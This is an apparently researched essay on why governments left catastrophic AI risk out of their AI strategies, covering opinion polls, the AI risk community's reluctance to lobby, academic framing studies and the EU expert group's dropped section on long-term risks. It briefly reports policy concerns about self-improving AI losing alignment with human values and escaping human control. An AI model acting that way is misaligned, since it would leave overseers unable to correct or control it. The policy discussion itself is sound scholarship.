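An open-ended question is the strictest test of whether an issue is on people's minds. Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list of answers, and staff sort the responses into categories afterwards. The July 2026 poll surveyed 1,200 adults, and Gallup (2026) published it in full.

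In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category that best fits AI is "advancement of computers/technology". No more than 1% of respondents named it in any month from January to September 2026, and in most months fewer than half a per cent did. In September, 31% named an economic problem and 30% named the government or poor leadership. Since so few people named technology when AI was in the news every day, it is very unlikely that many did so between 2016 and 2022.

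The answers in each poll add up to about 133%, so people name only one or two problems each, and a danger that everybody ranked fifth would not show up in the results. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI might also be counted under unemployment. But politicians face a similar limit, because an election campaign has room for only a few subjects.

### Polls since ChatGPT

Monmouth repeated its 2015 question from 26 to 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. The identical wording makes this the best comparison over time.

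| How worried about a threat to human existence | 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat | 28% | 30% |
| Not too | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all | 27% | 16% |
| Adults polled | 1,005 | 805 |

The share who were worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. The polls' margins of error were 3.1 and 5.7 points, so the margin on the difference is √(3.1² + 5.7²), or about 6.5 points, and the 11-point rise is probably real. However, Monmouth University (2023) had added questions about ChatGPT and facial recognition, and one about a federal agency to regulate AI came immediately before the question about human existence. Hearing that AI might need a regulator could have made it seem more dangerous. The share who thought thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy hardly changed, from 72% in 2015 to 73% in 2023.

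Later polls used different wording, so their results can't be added to this comparison. After the open letter of March 2023, Reuters polled 4,415 American adults. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reports that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity and 22% did not. "Risks to humanity" covers more than extinction, and people can agree that a risk exists without being worried about it.

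The newest surveys find widespread unease. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Chapman University survey the same month found that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change (Marketplace, 2026, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*). Among American workers, 27% worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

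Optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, although worry was high in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In the EU, 66% of people feared that AI and robots would eliminate jobs, down from 72% in an earlier survey (Euronews, 2025).

This unease has not made AI a leading election issue in the United States. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). That October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years.

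### Whether the public led or followed in 2023

Monmouth finished polling seven weeks before the open letter and about four months before the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. More than half of Americans were already worried, so neither statement can have caused the rise since 2015. ChatGPT might have, but it had been out for only two months, and 40% of those polled had not heard of it or anything like it. The rise could also have happened at any time in the previous eight years, and Rasmussen's 57% in 2019 suggests that some of it came early.

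The earlier warnings by Hawking and Musk don't seem to have been the main source of the worry either. In both Monmouth polls, people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. This is weak evidence, because people who follow the news about AI are more likely to be graduates, who tend to worry less.

Experiments on whether prominent warnings change public opinion have had mixed results. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it. But in 2018, Zhang and Dafoe showed some people a short article quoting Hawking on the danger that an AI arms race poses to civilisation, and it did not change their views on military spending or cooperation with China. A similar article quoting Musk slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI.

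The public was therefore worried before most politicians mentioned the subject, but there is no sign that public concern led politicians to raise it. The open letter prompted Doocy's question at the White House in March 2023, and Britain announced its taskforce the following month. Three years later, hardly any Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. Comparable monthly figures for Britain would be a better test, since Britain moved first, but British voters probably weren't demanding an AI safety taskforce while Americans were worried about inflation.

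### Whether low salience explains the framing

The main problem with this explanation is that the public paid little attention to AI competitiveness or AI ethics either. In 2017, fewer than half of EU residents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year, and only 9% of the British public had heard of machine learning, according to polls that Zhang and Dafoe cite. The European Commission still produced an AI strategy in 2018, and the British government produced one in 2021, though no electorate had asked for them.

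Governments did not follow the public's ranking of AI's problems. Americans placed bias in criminal justice, the subject of ProPublica's COMPAS study, in the same low group as an accident that kills a tenth of humanity. Officials who took their priorities from such polls would have neglected both. They would also have been more pessimistic about jobs, since by 2015 nearly three-quarters of Americans thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy. Most national strategies instead presented AI as a source of growth.

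A better version of the argument is that politicians tie new technologies to voters' existing concerns, so ministers described AI as an economic opportunity because voters care about the economy. This is probably partly true, but it fits the timing badly in the United States. In Gallup's series, the share of Americans naming an economic problem fell from 33% in September 2016 to 12% in September 2018. Trump signed his order on American leadership in AI a few months later, when economic worries were unusually low. China's leaders, who face no competitive elections, also put growth first.

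Governments also act on many issues that voters rarely mention. In the first nine months of 2026, terrorism, the situation with China and climate change each got 1% or less in Gallup's open question, yet American officials continued to hunt terrorists and restrict chip sales to China. Agencies, budgets and laws keep that work going between crises, and catastrophic risk from AI had none of these before 2023.

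Because AI was a low priority for voters, officials were free to choose whether to mention catastrophic risk. Zhang and Dafoe observed in 2019 that public opinion had not shaped much of the discussion of AI among technologists and policymakers. Officials could leave extinction out of a strategy without having to defend the omission to voters, or include it without losing many votes. Their choice then depended on their department's remit, the advice they received and who came to see them. If voters had been as insistent about AI as they were about inflation, ministers would surely have said something about catastrophe, even without a solution.

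## The AI risk community's caution about approaching governments

Voters were not pressing ministers about AI catastrophe, so any pressure had to come from the few people who already believed in the danger, and most of them chose not to press very hard. On this explanation, governments left catastrophic risk out of their plans partly because hardly anyone asked them to include it.

### A small community with few policy specialists

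Five organisations were at the centre of this community. MIRI, in California, studied the mathematics of giving a machine the right goals. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also worked on other dangers, such as engineered diseases. The Future of Life Institute organised conferences and open letters. Open Philanthropy, the American funder now called Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the others' work.

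Even at the end of 2022, only about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, though the figure could have been between 200 and 1,000. Roughly three-quarters did technical research, which left about 100 for strategy, policy and advocacy combined.

The field was very small when governments were writing their first strategies. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the Oxford institute, estimated in his 2017 career guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, that less than 10% of work on AI policy concerned the highly capable systems of the future. His nearly complete list of places doing serious long-term work had eight entries, three of them laboratories building AI.

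Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) lists the funder's grants for AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. It includes a rough guess at how much of each grant went to governance.

| Year | Grants at least partly for AI governance | Of these, more than 90% for governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 |
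| 2017 | 6 | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 |

Only four of the 22 grants in the last column came before 2018, and the White House and China had already published their plans by then. The column counts grants, not dollars, and the only governance grant in 2019 went to a large new research centre at Georgetown University.

### Why the community held back

Carrick Flynn, who managed the Oxford institute's programme on AI strategy, described a "wide consensus in the community" that, apart from a few robust recommendations, nobody should propose concrete policies prematurely (*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, 2017). He wrote that laws are hard to reverse and that it is "much easier to start an arms race than to stop it".

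Warning governments about superintelligence could start a race to build it, because the warning implies both that such a machine would be immensely powerful and that its makers might lose control of it. Ministers who believe only the first part have a reason to build it before their rivals do. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) expected developers in such a race to spend less on safety research and to refuse delays for testing.

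They also worried about "ill-conceived regulation being rushed through in haste" if AI advanced very fast. Strictly speaking, that is a reason to prepare good rules early rather than wait.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's governance grants, had a more basic doubt about regulation. Tighter rules in America and Europe might make catastrophe less likely, or they might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", because he did not know whether the effect would be positive or negative, and he illustrated it with two imaginary grants of $1 million:

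- The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units.
- The second has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units.

The second grant is twice as likely to help as to hurt, but the risk of harm halves its expected value, which often puts such a grant below the funder's threshold. The expected value is still positive, so while the calculation is a good reason for a funder to spend its money on something better, it is a weaker reason for a whole community to avoid working on regulation.

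Many people also wanted to stay on good terms with AI researchers, who would have to adopt any safety methods the community invented. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thought a campaign to slow research through regulation would fail because everyone likes new technology and the jobs it creates. He also expected it to make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Yudkowsky also worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading laboratories.

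The fear that AI safety would become partisan is harder to date. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2025, Berger and Oehlsen called it a mistake to frame safety in partisan terms. By then AI safety had well-financed opponents, which it did not have in 2016, so this fear may have developed later.

The most common reason for caution was that people did not know what to ask governments to do. Flynn could not say whether governments should set up a national AI laboratory, spend more on AI research or make developers strictly liable for accidents. Bostrom and colleagues offered criteria for judging policies and left concrete proposals as "a task for further research". One criterion was fast progress, so that people alive today could enjoy the benefits, and another might require intensive global surveillance. Neither was specific enough for a minister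 to act on. Brundage recommended research over advocacy, "given the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote".

One reader replied to Flynn under the heading *AI policy is important, but we don’t really know where to begin*. The reader understood him to offer three options: do research to clarify the basic questions, help run organisations such as the Oxford institute, or get into a position to influence policy and wait for its aims to become clear.

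The aims were still unclear four years later. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) reported that he had discussed possible goals with veterans of the field for hundreds of hours. They could not agree on whether faster or slower AI progress was safer, and perhaps agreed even less than they had a few years before. He suggested that people build credibility over "many years of dedicated service" so that they could be useful in an "AI crunch time", which he thought would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 if it came this century. Britain announced its AI taskforce 21 months after he wrote this.

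### The reaction to the White House report of 2016

The community's restraint is clearest in its response to the American council's report. The council had advised that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". MIRI called the result "very promising" and reprinted the advice without objecting, whereas an environmental group given the same answer about climate change would have protested publicly.

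The council had acknowledged the debate, recommended research on longer-term risks and cited one of MIRI's papers. Two years after *Superintelligence* came out, this was real progress for MIRI, a small non-profit whose subject many AI researchers considered silly.

The AI risk community had also asked governments for little. Andrew Critch, who answered the White House's call for comments on MIRI's behalf, made a sensible request that would not have changed any law. He wanted universities to teach AI researchers a "security mindset", the habit of searching for ways a system might fail. He wrote that people in computer security learn this from dealing with human attackers, whereas machine-learning researchers tend to build something and see what happens.

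The Future of Life Institute was just as mild. In June 2016, it published *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016), which covered the first two White House workshops. Etzioni had opened the series by saying there was ample time to deal with general AI later and people should concentrate on jobs and privacy. Conn noted that many speakers preferred to focus on short-term issues, but added that solving them would also help make general AI safe. Four months later, the council used much the same argument to justify leaving superintelligence out of current policy.

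The institute's moderation was useful to people who wanted the government to do less. The institute had written that civilisation was in a race between the power of technology and the wisdom to manage it, and that the way to win was to support safety research rather than impede the technology. Hagemann quoted this approvingly in the submission that MIRI excerpted.

MIRI's praise came after the report, so it cannot have caused the council's decision. But it meant that officials faced no backlash for the decision, even from the people with the most reason to complain.

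### Approaches the community did make

Some people concerned about AI risk did approach governments. Bostrom appeared before a Lords committee and spoke at a joint meeting of parliamentary groups, and his institute sent evidence to both Houses. Russell briefed the scientists of JASON. Cambridge researchers campaigned for the Lords inquiry into extreme risks and made a submission to the EU's expert group on AI. Matheny and a few other sympathisers took government jobs.

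Open Philanthropy also paid for work at institutions that officials in Washington already trusted for advice. By 2020 it had made grants to the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security and the Wilson Center. Muehlhauser wrote that most of the money for governance went to people who did not share the community's concern for the very long-term future and might never have heard of it. Officials who dealt with these experts would have learned about chips, testing and rivalry with China, often without hearing why Open Philanthropy funded the work.

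The community was bolder about autonomous weapons. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by thousands of AI researchers, calling for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The institute was evidently willing to demand a new international law when it knew which law it wanted.

When the AI risk community raised superintelligence with governments, it usually informed officials and asked for research money. Musk went further in 2017 when he told US governors that AI needed a regulator, but he was speaking for himself.

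### Katja Grace on slowing down AI

On 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) asked why people who feared that AI would kill everyone had barely discussed trying to slow it down. Grace thought the subject had been under a "quasi-taboo". Her friends would plan to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but call it unrealistic to persuade a lot of people to stop building dangerous ones. She wrote that if they had been equally pessimistic about the technical problem, there would have been no AI safety community.

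She answered people who thought restraint was impossible by listing valuable technologies that people had held back. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Many countries gave up human cloning though no treaty forced them to.

She also used some simple game theory to question the fear of a race. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, but if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both players 10. A player's expected payoffs are then:

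| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is to do whatever the other player does, so two players who trusted each other could both hold back. If p is the chance of disaster, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is positive only when p is below 45%. If the other player is building, joining in is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so joining is better whenever p is below 90%. Only players who put the risk under 45% should race regardless of what the other does. Grace stressed that her numbers were made up, and real extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the expense of building an AI, which makes racing look worse.

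The model complicates her argument, though, because governments act on their own estimate of p, not the community's. Officials in 2016 thought the chance of disaster negligible, and in the model, racing is the best choice when p is very low. The people who kept quiet for fear of starting a race were therefore reasoning soundly about governments at the time. But they overlooked that the race might start without them, as it did by 2017, when China published its plan.

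Grace was less worried than Muehlhauser about clumsy regulation. Badly informed rules slow things down every day, usually by accident, so regulators who want to slow AI down do not need to understand much about it. This is a fair answer to the charge that officials are ignorant, but it does not address Muehlhauser's worry that the work would move to a less careful country.

She also doubted that the public was hard to convince. A make-up artist and a taxi driver in Santiago had both readily agreed with her that AI was dangerous. These are anecdotes, but the polls support her view. She admitted that she had seen only her own part of the community and that things might be different in Washington.

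### Whether an earlier push would have worked

Some of the people involved have since changed their approach. Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", without an explanation. In May 2025, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* appeared on the forum where Muehlhauser had advised people to build their credibility. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose institute had praised the 2016 report, published a book for the general public in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and now visit policymakers in Washington.

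The argument that caution delayed government action by years rests mainly on how quickly some politicians responded when people did speak up. Hickenlooper left Musk's 2017 talk wanting to know what to do. Britain announced its taskforce about a month after the open letter of March 2023. On this view, if the community had made the same demands in 2018, governments would have had five more years to hire experts and write rules.

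But ChatGPT had made the demands of 2023 much easier to take seriously, and even then some policymakers did not. In *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), published on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe meeting policymakers who assume that AI companies have their systems under control. An adviser told them in June 2025 that most of Congress did not seem to believe companies that openly said they were building superintelligence. That August, they concluded that governments were not close to responding seriously. If politicians doubted the companies themselves in 2025, they would hardly have believed a philosopher who warned about superintelligence in 2018.

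The campaign against autonomous weapons is probably the best test of an early push, because it had a specific request and respected supporters. It does not seem to have turned AI researchers against the institute that ran it, which counts against Byrnes's fear. The campaign has also been very slow. In September 2026, 11 years after the letter, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute's website. A campaign about machines that did not yet exist would surely have been even slower.

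Berger and Oehlsen defend Open Philanthropy's early strategy by arguing that there were few obvious ways to help when it started in 2015. So it paid for research, new institutions and the training of specialists, and deliberately funded people who disagreed with one another. Berger and Oehlsen are judging their own organisation's decisions, but the record of confusion from Flynn to Muehlhauser supports their argument.

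Open Philanthropy had a successful precedent in mind. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, two American foundations funded a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, a co-author, presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed after the meeting to help draft a bill. Nunn recalled that they built a consensus in the Senate within three to four weeks. The programme they created had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads by 2013, according to Open Philanthropy.

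Carter's group had its analysis ready when the crisis came and could turn it into law at once, so it did not need years of lobbying. By November 2022 the AI risk community had prepared people and institutions, but very little that a legislator could have copied into a bill. It could have drafted such measures privately, at almost no risk to its reputation or to relations between states. Its reluctance to lobby in 2016 or 2018 probably made little difference to how governments framed AI, since officials had heard the warning and had other reasons to set it aside. Its failure to write proposals mattered more by 2021, when the British government promised to take general AI seriously but had no specific measure to carry out the promise.

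## How scholars weigh the explanations, and where the explanations disagree

Much of the evidence so far comes from people who took part in the events or took a side in the debate. Academic researchers have studied the same strategies and reports more systematically, but most asked how governments described AI rather than why those descriptions left out catastrophic risk.

### What researchers found in the documents

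Scholars usually use frame analysis, which owes much to the policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön. They treated a policy frame as a story about what needs fixing and how to fix it. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (2021), Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues looked for such stories in 49 documents on AI from the EU and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018. The documents included work by governments, think tanks, campaigners and consultancies. Six researchers sorted the passages by topic and met regularly to compare results.

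The documents often blamed AI's problems on the power of a few large companies, and proposed a more active state and wider public debate as remedies. This counts against the strongest version of the lobbying explanation, because companies that controlled official language would hardly have allowed such criticism. But some of the harshest criticism came from campaigners and advisory bodies, which had less power than ministries.

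Frame analysts also look for what a frame leaves out. Ulnicane and colleagues noted that the documents contained little about how interest groups might capture public consultations. They did not list catastrophe among the omissions, and they called Hawking's and Musk's warnings "alarmist". These scholars seem to have shared the officials' view of which risks deserved attention. They also excluded consultation responses, which contained many of the explicit warnings, from their sample.

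Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, comes closer to identifying a cause. Technology policy became a separate field in the 1950s and 1960s, and governments tied it to economic growth from the start. American spending rose when officials feared a Soviet lead in space, and again when they feared a Japanese lead in the 1980s. European programmes grew out of worry about falling behind the United States, then Japan, and recently China. People who think about technology this way tend to assume its results are good. A newer approach, which spread in the early 2000s, directs technology at problems such as disease and climate change, and its supporters accept that technology can also do harm.

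On this account, officials wrote about AI the way they had learned to write about earlier technologies. This would explain why governments thought of AI as an industry in the first place, which the explanation from ministries' remits does not. Habit can't be the whole answer, though, because governments had treated nuclear technology as a danger as well as an industry.

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compared the official AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany as stories about the future. All four governments told much the same story, in which AI was coming whatever anyone did, a country that fell behind would lose prosperity or security, and the outcome was uncertain enough to need strong leaders. Bareis and Katzenbach noted that this is inconsistent, because leaders have little to decide if nobody can stop AI. They expected the governments'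 promises and funding to make it hard to change course later.

A government that accepts the story that AI is inevitable and rivals are hurrying sees no point in asking whether to slow down, so its strategy could leave out catastrophe without anyone deciding to exclude it. But people who fear superintelligence often think it inevitable too, as Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, observe of Bostrom and Tegmark. Believing that AI is inevitable can therefore lead people to warn of catastrophe as easily as to ignore it.

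The American texts that Bareis and Katzenbach analysed all date from 2018 or later, so they exclude the 2016 White House report, which has a passage on human extinction. Including that report might have made the four countries look less alike.

### Accounts of the people involved

Ritchie and colleagues' account of British policy is the closest thing to a national history. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began inside Bostrom's institute, and they rely mainly on published reports, speeches and policy papers. According to them, researchers outside government worried about severe harm from future systems, while legislators and regulators dealt with unfair results from existing ones.

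Some scholars also stress ordinary British politics. Boris Johnson rebranded Theresa May's "agile" regulation as "pro-innovation", but his resignation in 2022 disrupted the work on AI rules, and his successor, Liz Truss, was in office for only 49 days. Frequent changes of prime minister are a plausible reason why the 2021 promise to study long-term dangers led to so little, though the promise never had a budget or deadline.

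The history by Ritchie and colleagues recounts events in order and doesn't test one cause against another. Its reliance on published texts can also mislead. For example, they write that Johnson's 2019 speech to the United Nations brought the focus back to the most extreme risks, though the speech was mostly about data and surveillance.

The essay in The New Atlantis rejects the common idea that lawmakers struggle to keep up with technology. Governments funded AI research, gave companies tax breaks and designed rules to encourage people to use the products. If governments were sponsoring AI all along, they had a reason to play down its dangers even without lobbying. Industry's influence would then matter less, since companies and governments already wanted much the same thing.

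In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues study the people who were trying to warn of catastrophic risk. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. These activities mostly recruit and train members, although the community also engages in policy advocacy.

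Ahmed and colleagues trace the community's move into the mainstream partly to 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began funding it on a large scale. This fits the view that the community had been too small to influence governments earlier. But his exchange went bankrupt that November, the month ChatGPT came out, so the effect of his money is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT.

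### The shortage of interviews and archives

Almost nobody has written the history of these decisions from interviews or government archives. Ulnicane and colleagues called for research on what policymakers do as well as what they write. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) urged people working on catastrophic risk, who were studying which policies states should adopt, to study how states adopt them as well. *AI policymaking as drama* is a rare account by researchers who took part in consultations in two countries. They found that hype and a sense of inevitability dominated the discussion.

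Other evidence from inside government is scattered. It includes Hilton's interviews with civil servants and the minutes that campaigners obtained on the EU's AI Act. Britain normally releases government papers after 20 years, so those from 2016 should appear in the mid-2030s. Until then, historians can rarely tell what drafters considered and cut from the documents that governments published.

### Kingdon's model

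In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon published what became a standard theory of how governments take up a subject. He thought that policy changes when three things coincide:

- **A recognised problem:** officials see a situation as something they ought to deal with.
- **A ready solution:** specialists have already worked out a proposal that officials could adopt.
- **Political will:** the public mood and the people in office favour action.

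These usually develop separately. When they come together, a "policy window" opens, often briefly, and somebody has to connect the solution to the problem before the window closes. The bill on Soviet nuclear weapons that Ash Carter helped draft passed during such a window.

According to *Looking through a policy window*, researchers have rarely applied this model to technology policy and know little about how AI gets onto government agendas. Britain's 2021 strategy fits the model well because the government had written the problem down but had no worked-out remedy and no political reason to hurry. Leicht (2024) recalls in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that, after ChatGPT's release, organisations worried about the most advanced AI thought a policy window was opening.

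The model is easy to fit to events afterwards, because an analyst can always say that all three conditions were present if a policy passed, or that one was missing if it failed. It is more useful as a warning against looking for a single cause.

### Belief, incentive and capacity

The explanations disagree most about what governments lacked. They may have lacked belief, because officials did not think the danger was near or real. They may have lacked an incentive, because officials who did believe in the danger had more to lose than to gain by acting. Or they may have lacked capacity, because even willing officials had no responsible department, usable evidence, suitable measure or outside help. Belief, incentive and capacity correspond roughly to Kingdon's problem, political will and solution.

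The ethics community's influence is harder to classify. If the community drew attention away from catastrophic risk, it did so mainly by taking up officials' limited time, so its influence would fall under the capacity explanation.

The table takes the situation in 2018, changes one thing at a time, and gives the result that each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | The only change | Predicted result |
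|---|---|---|
| Belief: long timelines | Experts expect general AI within ten years | Strategies plan for it, even without a new remedy |
| Belief: sceptical researchers | Leading researchers accept the danger but keep their late dates | Governments treat the risk as real and fund long-term safety work |
| Incentive: lobbying | Companies stop lobbying | Binding rules replace voluntary principles, including for general-purpose AI |
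| Incentive: ridicule | The subject becomes respectable | Officials who were already worried speak up, without new evidence |
| Incentive: voters | Voters rank AI catastrophe among their top issues | Ministers promise action before they have a plan |
| Capacity: remits | One department becomes responsible for the risk | The risk appears in official documents every year |
| Capacity: evidence and levers | Researchers produce a reliable test for dangerous abilities and a rule based on it | Regulators adopt the rule, although ministers are no more worried |
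| Capacity: attention to ethics | Bias and privacy take up less of officials' time | Catastrophe fills some of the space |
| Capacity: cautious advocates | The AI risk community offers ministers a draft bill | At least one government adopts part of it |

Kingdon would have expected most of these changes to achieve little on their own. Cummings's time in Downing Street supports this view, since one powerful believer in catastrophic risk was not enough to produce a policy on it. The lobbying explanation supports a narrower prediction than the others, because less lobbying could have led to stricter AI rules that were still about bias.

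The predictions also help distinguish fear of ridicule from disbelief. If the subject becomes respectable, officials who feared ridicule should speak up quickly, while those who doubted the risk should stay quiet until someone persuades them.

### Comparing China, Africa and the West

Governments differ in many of these factors, so comparing countries is a first test of the explanations. If a government ignored catastrophic risk even where a factor was absent, that factor was not necessary for the result.

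China is the most useful comparison. Its leaders face no competitive elections, and the Communist Party has great influence over courts, newspapers and companies. Campaigners there have far less freedom than American ones to sue or embarrass a government over biased software. Yet its 2017 AI plan combined competitiveness and ethics much as Western strategies did, and mentioned catastrophic risk at most in passing.

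The Chinese mix differed from the Western one. Bareis and Katzenbach stress that China's planners also wanted to use AI for social control, expecting it to detect changes in "group cognition" and help in "effectively maintaining social stability". France's President Macron, by contrast, warned that technology could become a means of control instead of freedom.

The similarity weakens explanations that depend on Western voters, Western campaigners or lobbying in Brussels and Washington. It doesn't eliminate them, because different causes can lead to the same omission. Business may have had some influence in China too, since studies that Bareis and Katzenbach cite found that companies featured prominently in favourable coverage of AI there. Explanations based on long timelines and the lack of suitable measures fit China more easily, because both applied in Beijing as much as in Brussels.

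African governments provide a later comparison. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, rated the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union, and read 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026. All 14 strategies strongly emphasised development. Two rated high on safety, six low and the rest in between. Discussion of safety mostly concerned disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs, with little on advanced systems escaping human control.

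Iluobe and Selvan think that governments short of money for health and electricity treat distant risks as a luxury. Nearer harms also have identifiable victims and can be addressed with rules that regulators already know how to write. They add that large technology companies influence which issues governments consider important. These reasons concern governments' incentives and capacity more than their beliefs.

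The African strategies came after ChatGPT, when presidents and prime ministers elsewhere were openly discussing extinction, so officials are unlikely to have thought the subject was off limits. But Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and language models, according to an estimate that Iluobe and Selvan cite. An African president who feared superintelligence could do little about it alone, so African priorities are weak evidence about why Washington or London held back.

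A bigger problem for any such comparison is that governments copied one another. Ulnicane and colleagues found that several had reviewed other countries' policies before writing their own, and they also exchanged ideas at the OECD and the World Economic Forum. Suppose a government deciding on its own had an even chance of leaving out catastrophic risk. Thirty governments would all leave it out about once in a billion times if each decided on its own, but one time in eight if three did and the other 27 copied them. Thirty similar strategies may therefore reflect only a few independent decisions.

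Governments copying one another cannot explain everything, because the American report of 2016 was one of the earliest and best known, yet its discussion of extinction did not spread with its ideas about growth. British governments came closest to repeating that discussion. Britain had the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, and the United States had MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. This is the best sign from the comparison that advocates made a difference, at least in getting a few paragraphs into official documents. But officials in both countries could have picked up the idea from companies trying to build general AI, since DeepMind was in London and OpenAI was in California.

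## The removal of long-term risk from the EU ethics guidelines

The December 2018 draft of the EU's ethics guidelines listed self-improving general AI as a possible long-term danger. The final version, published four months later, mentioned it only in a footnote. Outsiders can rarely see what drafters cut from such documents, but in this case the earlier draft is public and several of the drafters have described the arguments.

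### The expert group

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018. It asked the group to write voluntary ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and then recommendations on policy and investment. The group had 52 members from 28 countries. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, represented Europe's universities. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society.

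In *No red lines*, a report based on interviews with members, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, including trade associations, which was exactly half the group. They counted only four experts in ethics. The software company SAP had three links to the group: one of its AI experts, its trade association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), internal documents show that the Commission had first planned for fewer members from companies and more from civil society.

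The 52 members also included Jaan Tallinn, from the AI risk community. He co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which noted his membership when the guidelines came out.

The group's rules told it to adopt documents by consensus and to vote only if consensus failed. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this stopped any one interest from imposing its views. She had coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knew the process well but also had a reason to defend it. Consensus does stop one interest from adding a passage, but it also lets a few members remove one by refusing to sign. If each of the 52 members independently had a 5% chance of finding a particular paragraph intolerable, the chance that all of them could accept it would be 0.95^52, or about 7%.

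### Section 5.5 of the draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The first chapter ended with five "critical concerns". Four were about existing or forthcoming technology: identifying people without their consent, machines that pass for humans, scoring citizens on their behaviour, and autonomous weapons. The fifth, in section 5.5, covered "potential longer-term concerns".

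The section was one paragraph long, with footnotes. The group wrote that all current AI was limited to particular domains and needed human engineers to specify its goals. Further ahead, some developments might have a very low probability but do very great harm. It gave three examples:

- **Artificial consciousness:** a system with subjective experience. Such systems might suffer, possibly in large numbers, and people might have to grant them rights.
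- **Artificial moral agents:** systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them, which would make it hard to hold any human responsible.
- **Self-improving general AI:** a general AI that builds a more powerful successor without supervision. The group warned that it "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had been careful, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived the redesign.

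The last of these is close to Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*. But the group asked only for money to reduce uncertainty about long-term risks, not for a ban or a licence. These risks included "black swans", events so rare that nobody can calculate their probability. The group also said that all three examples still seemed to belong to the very distant future, so even the draft accepted the long timelines that other governments gave as a reason to drop the subject.

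The group told readers that the section had been "highly controversial" among its members and asked for comments. Combining the three examples probably added to the disagreement. Metzinger had spent much of his career on consciousness, but a member who could accept a sentence about general AI might still object to one about machine suffering.

### The consultation

The public had six weeks to respond, until 1 February 2019, and sent more than 500 comments. Smuha says the comments contradicted one another on some subjects, and calls general AI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example". She says the disagreement reflected the same split inside the group.

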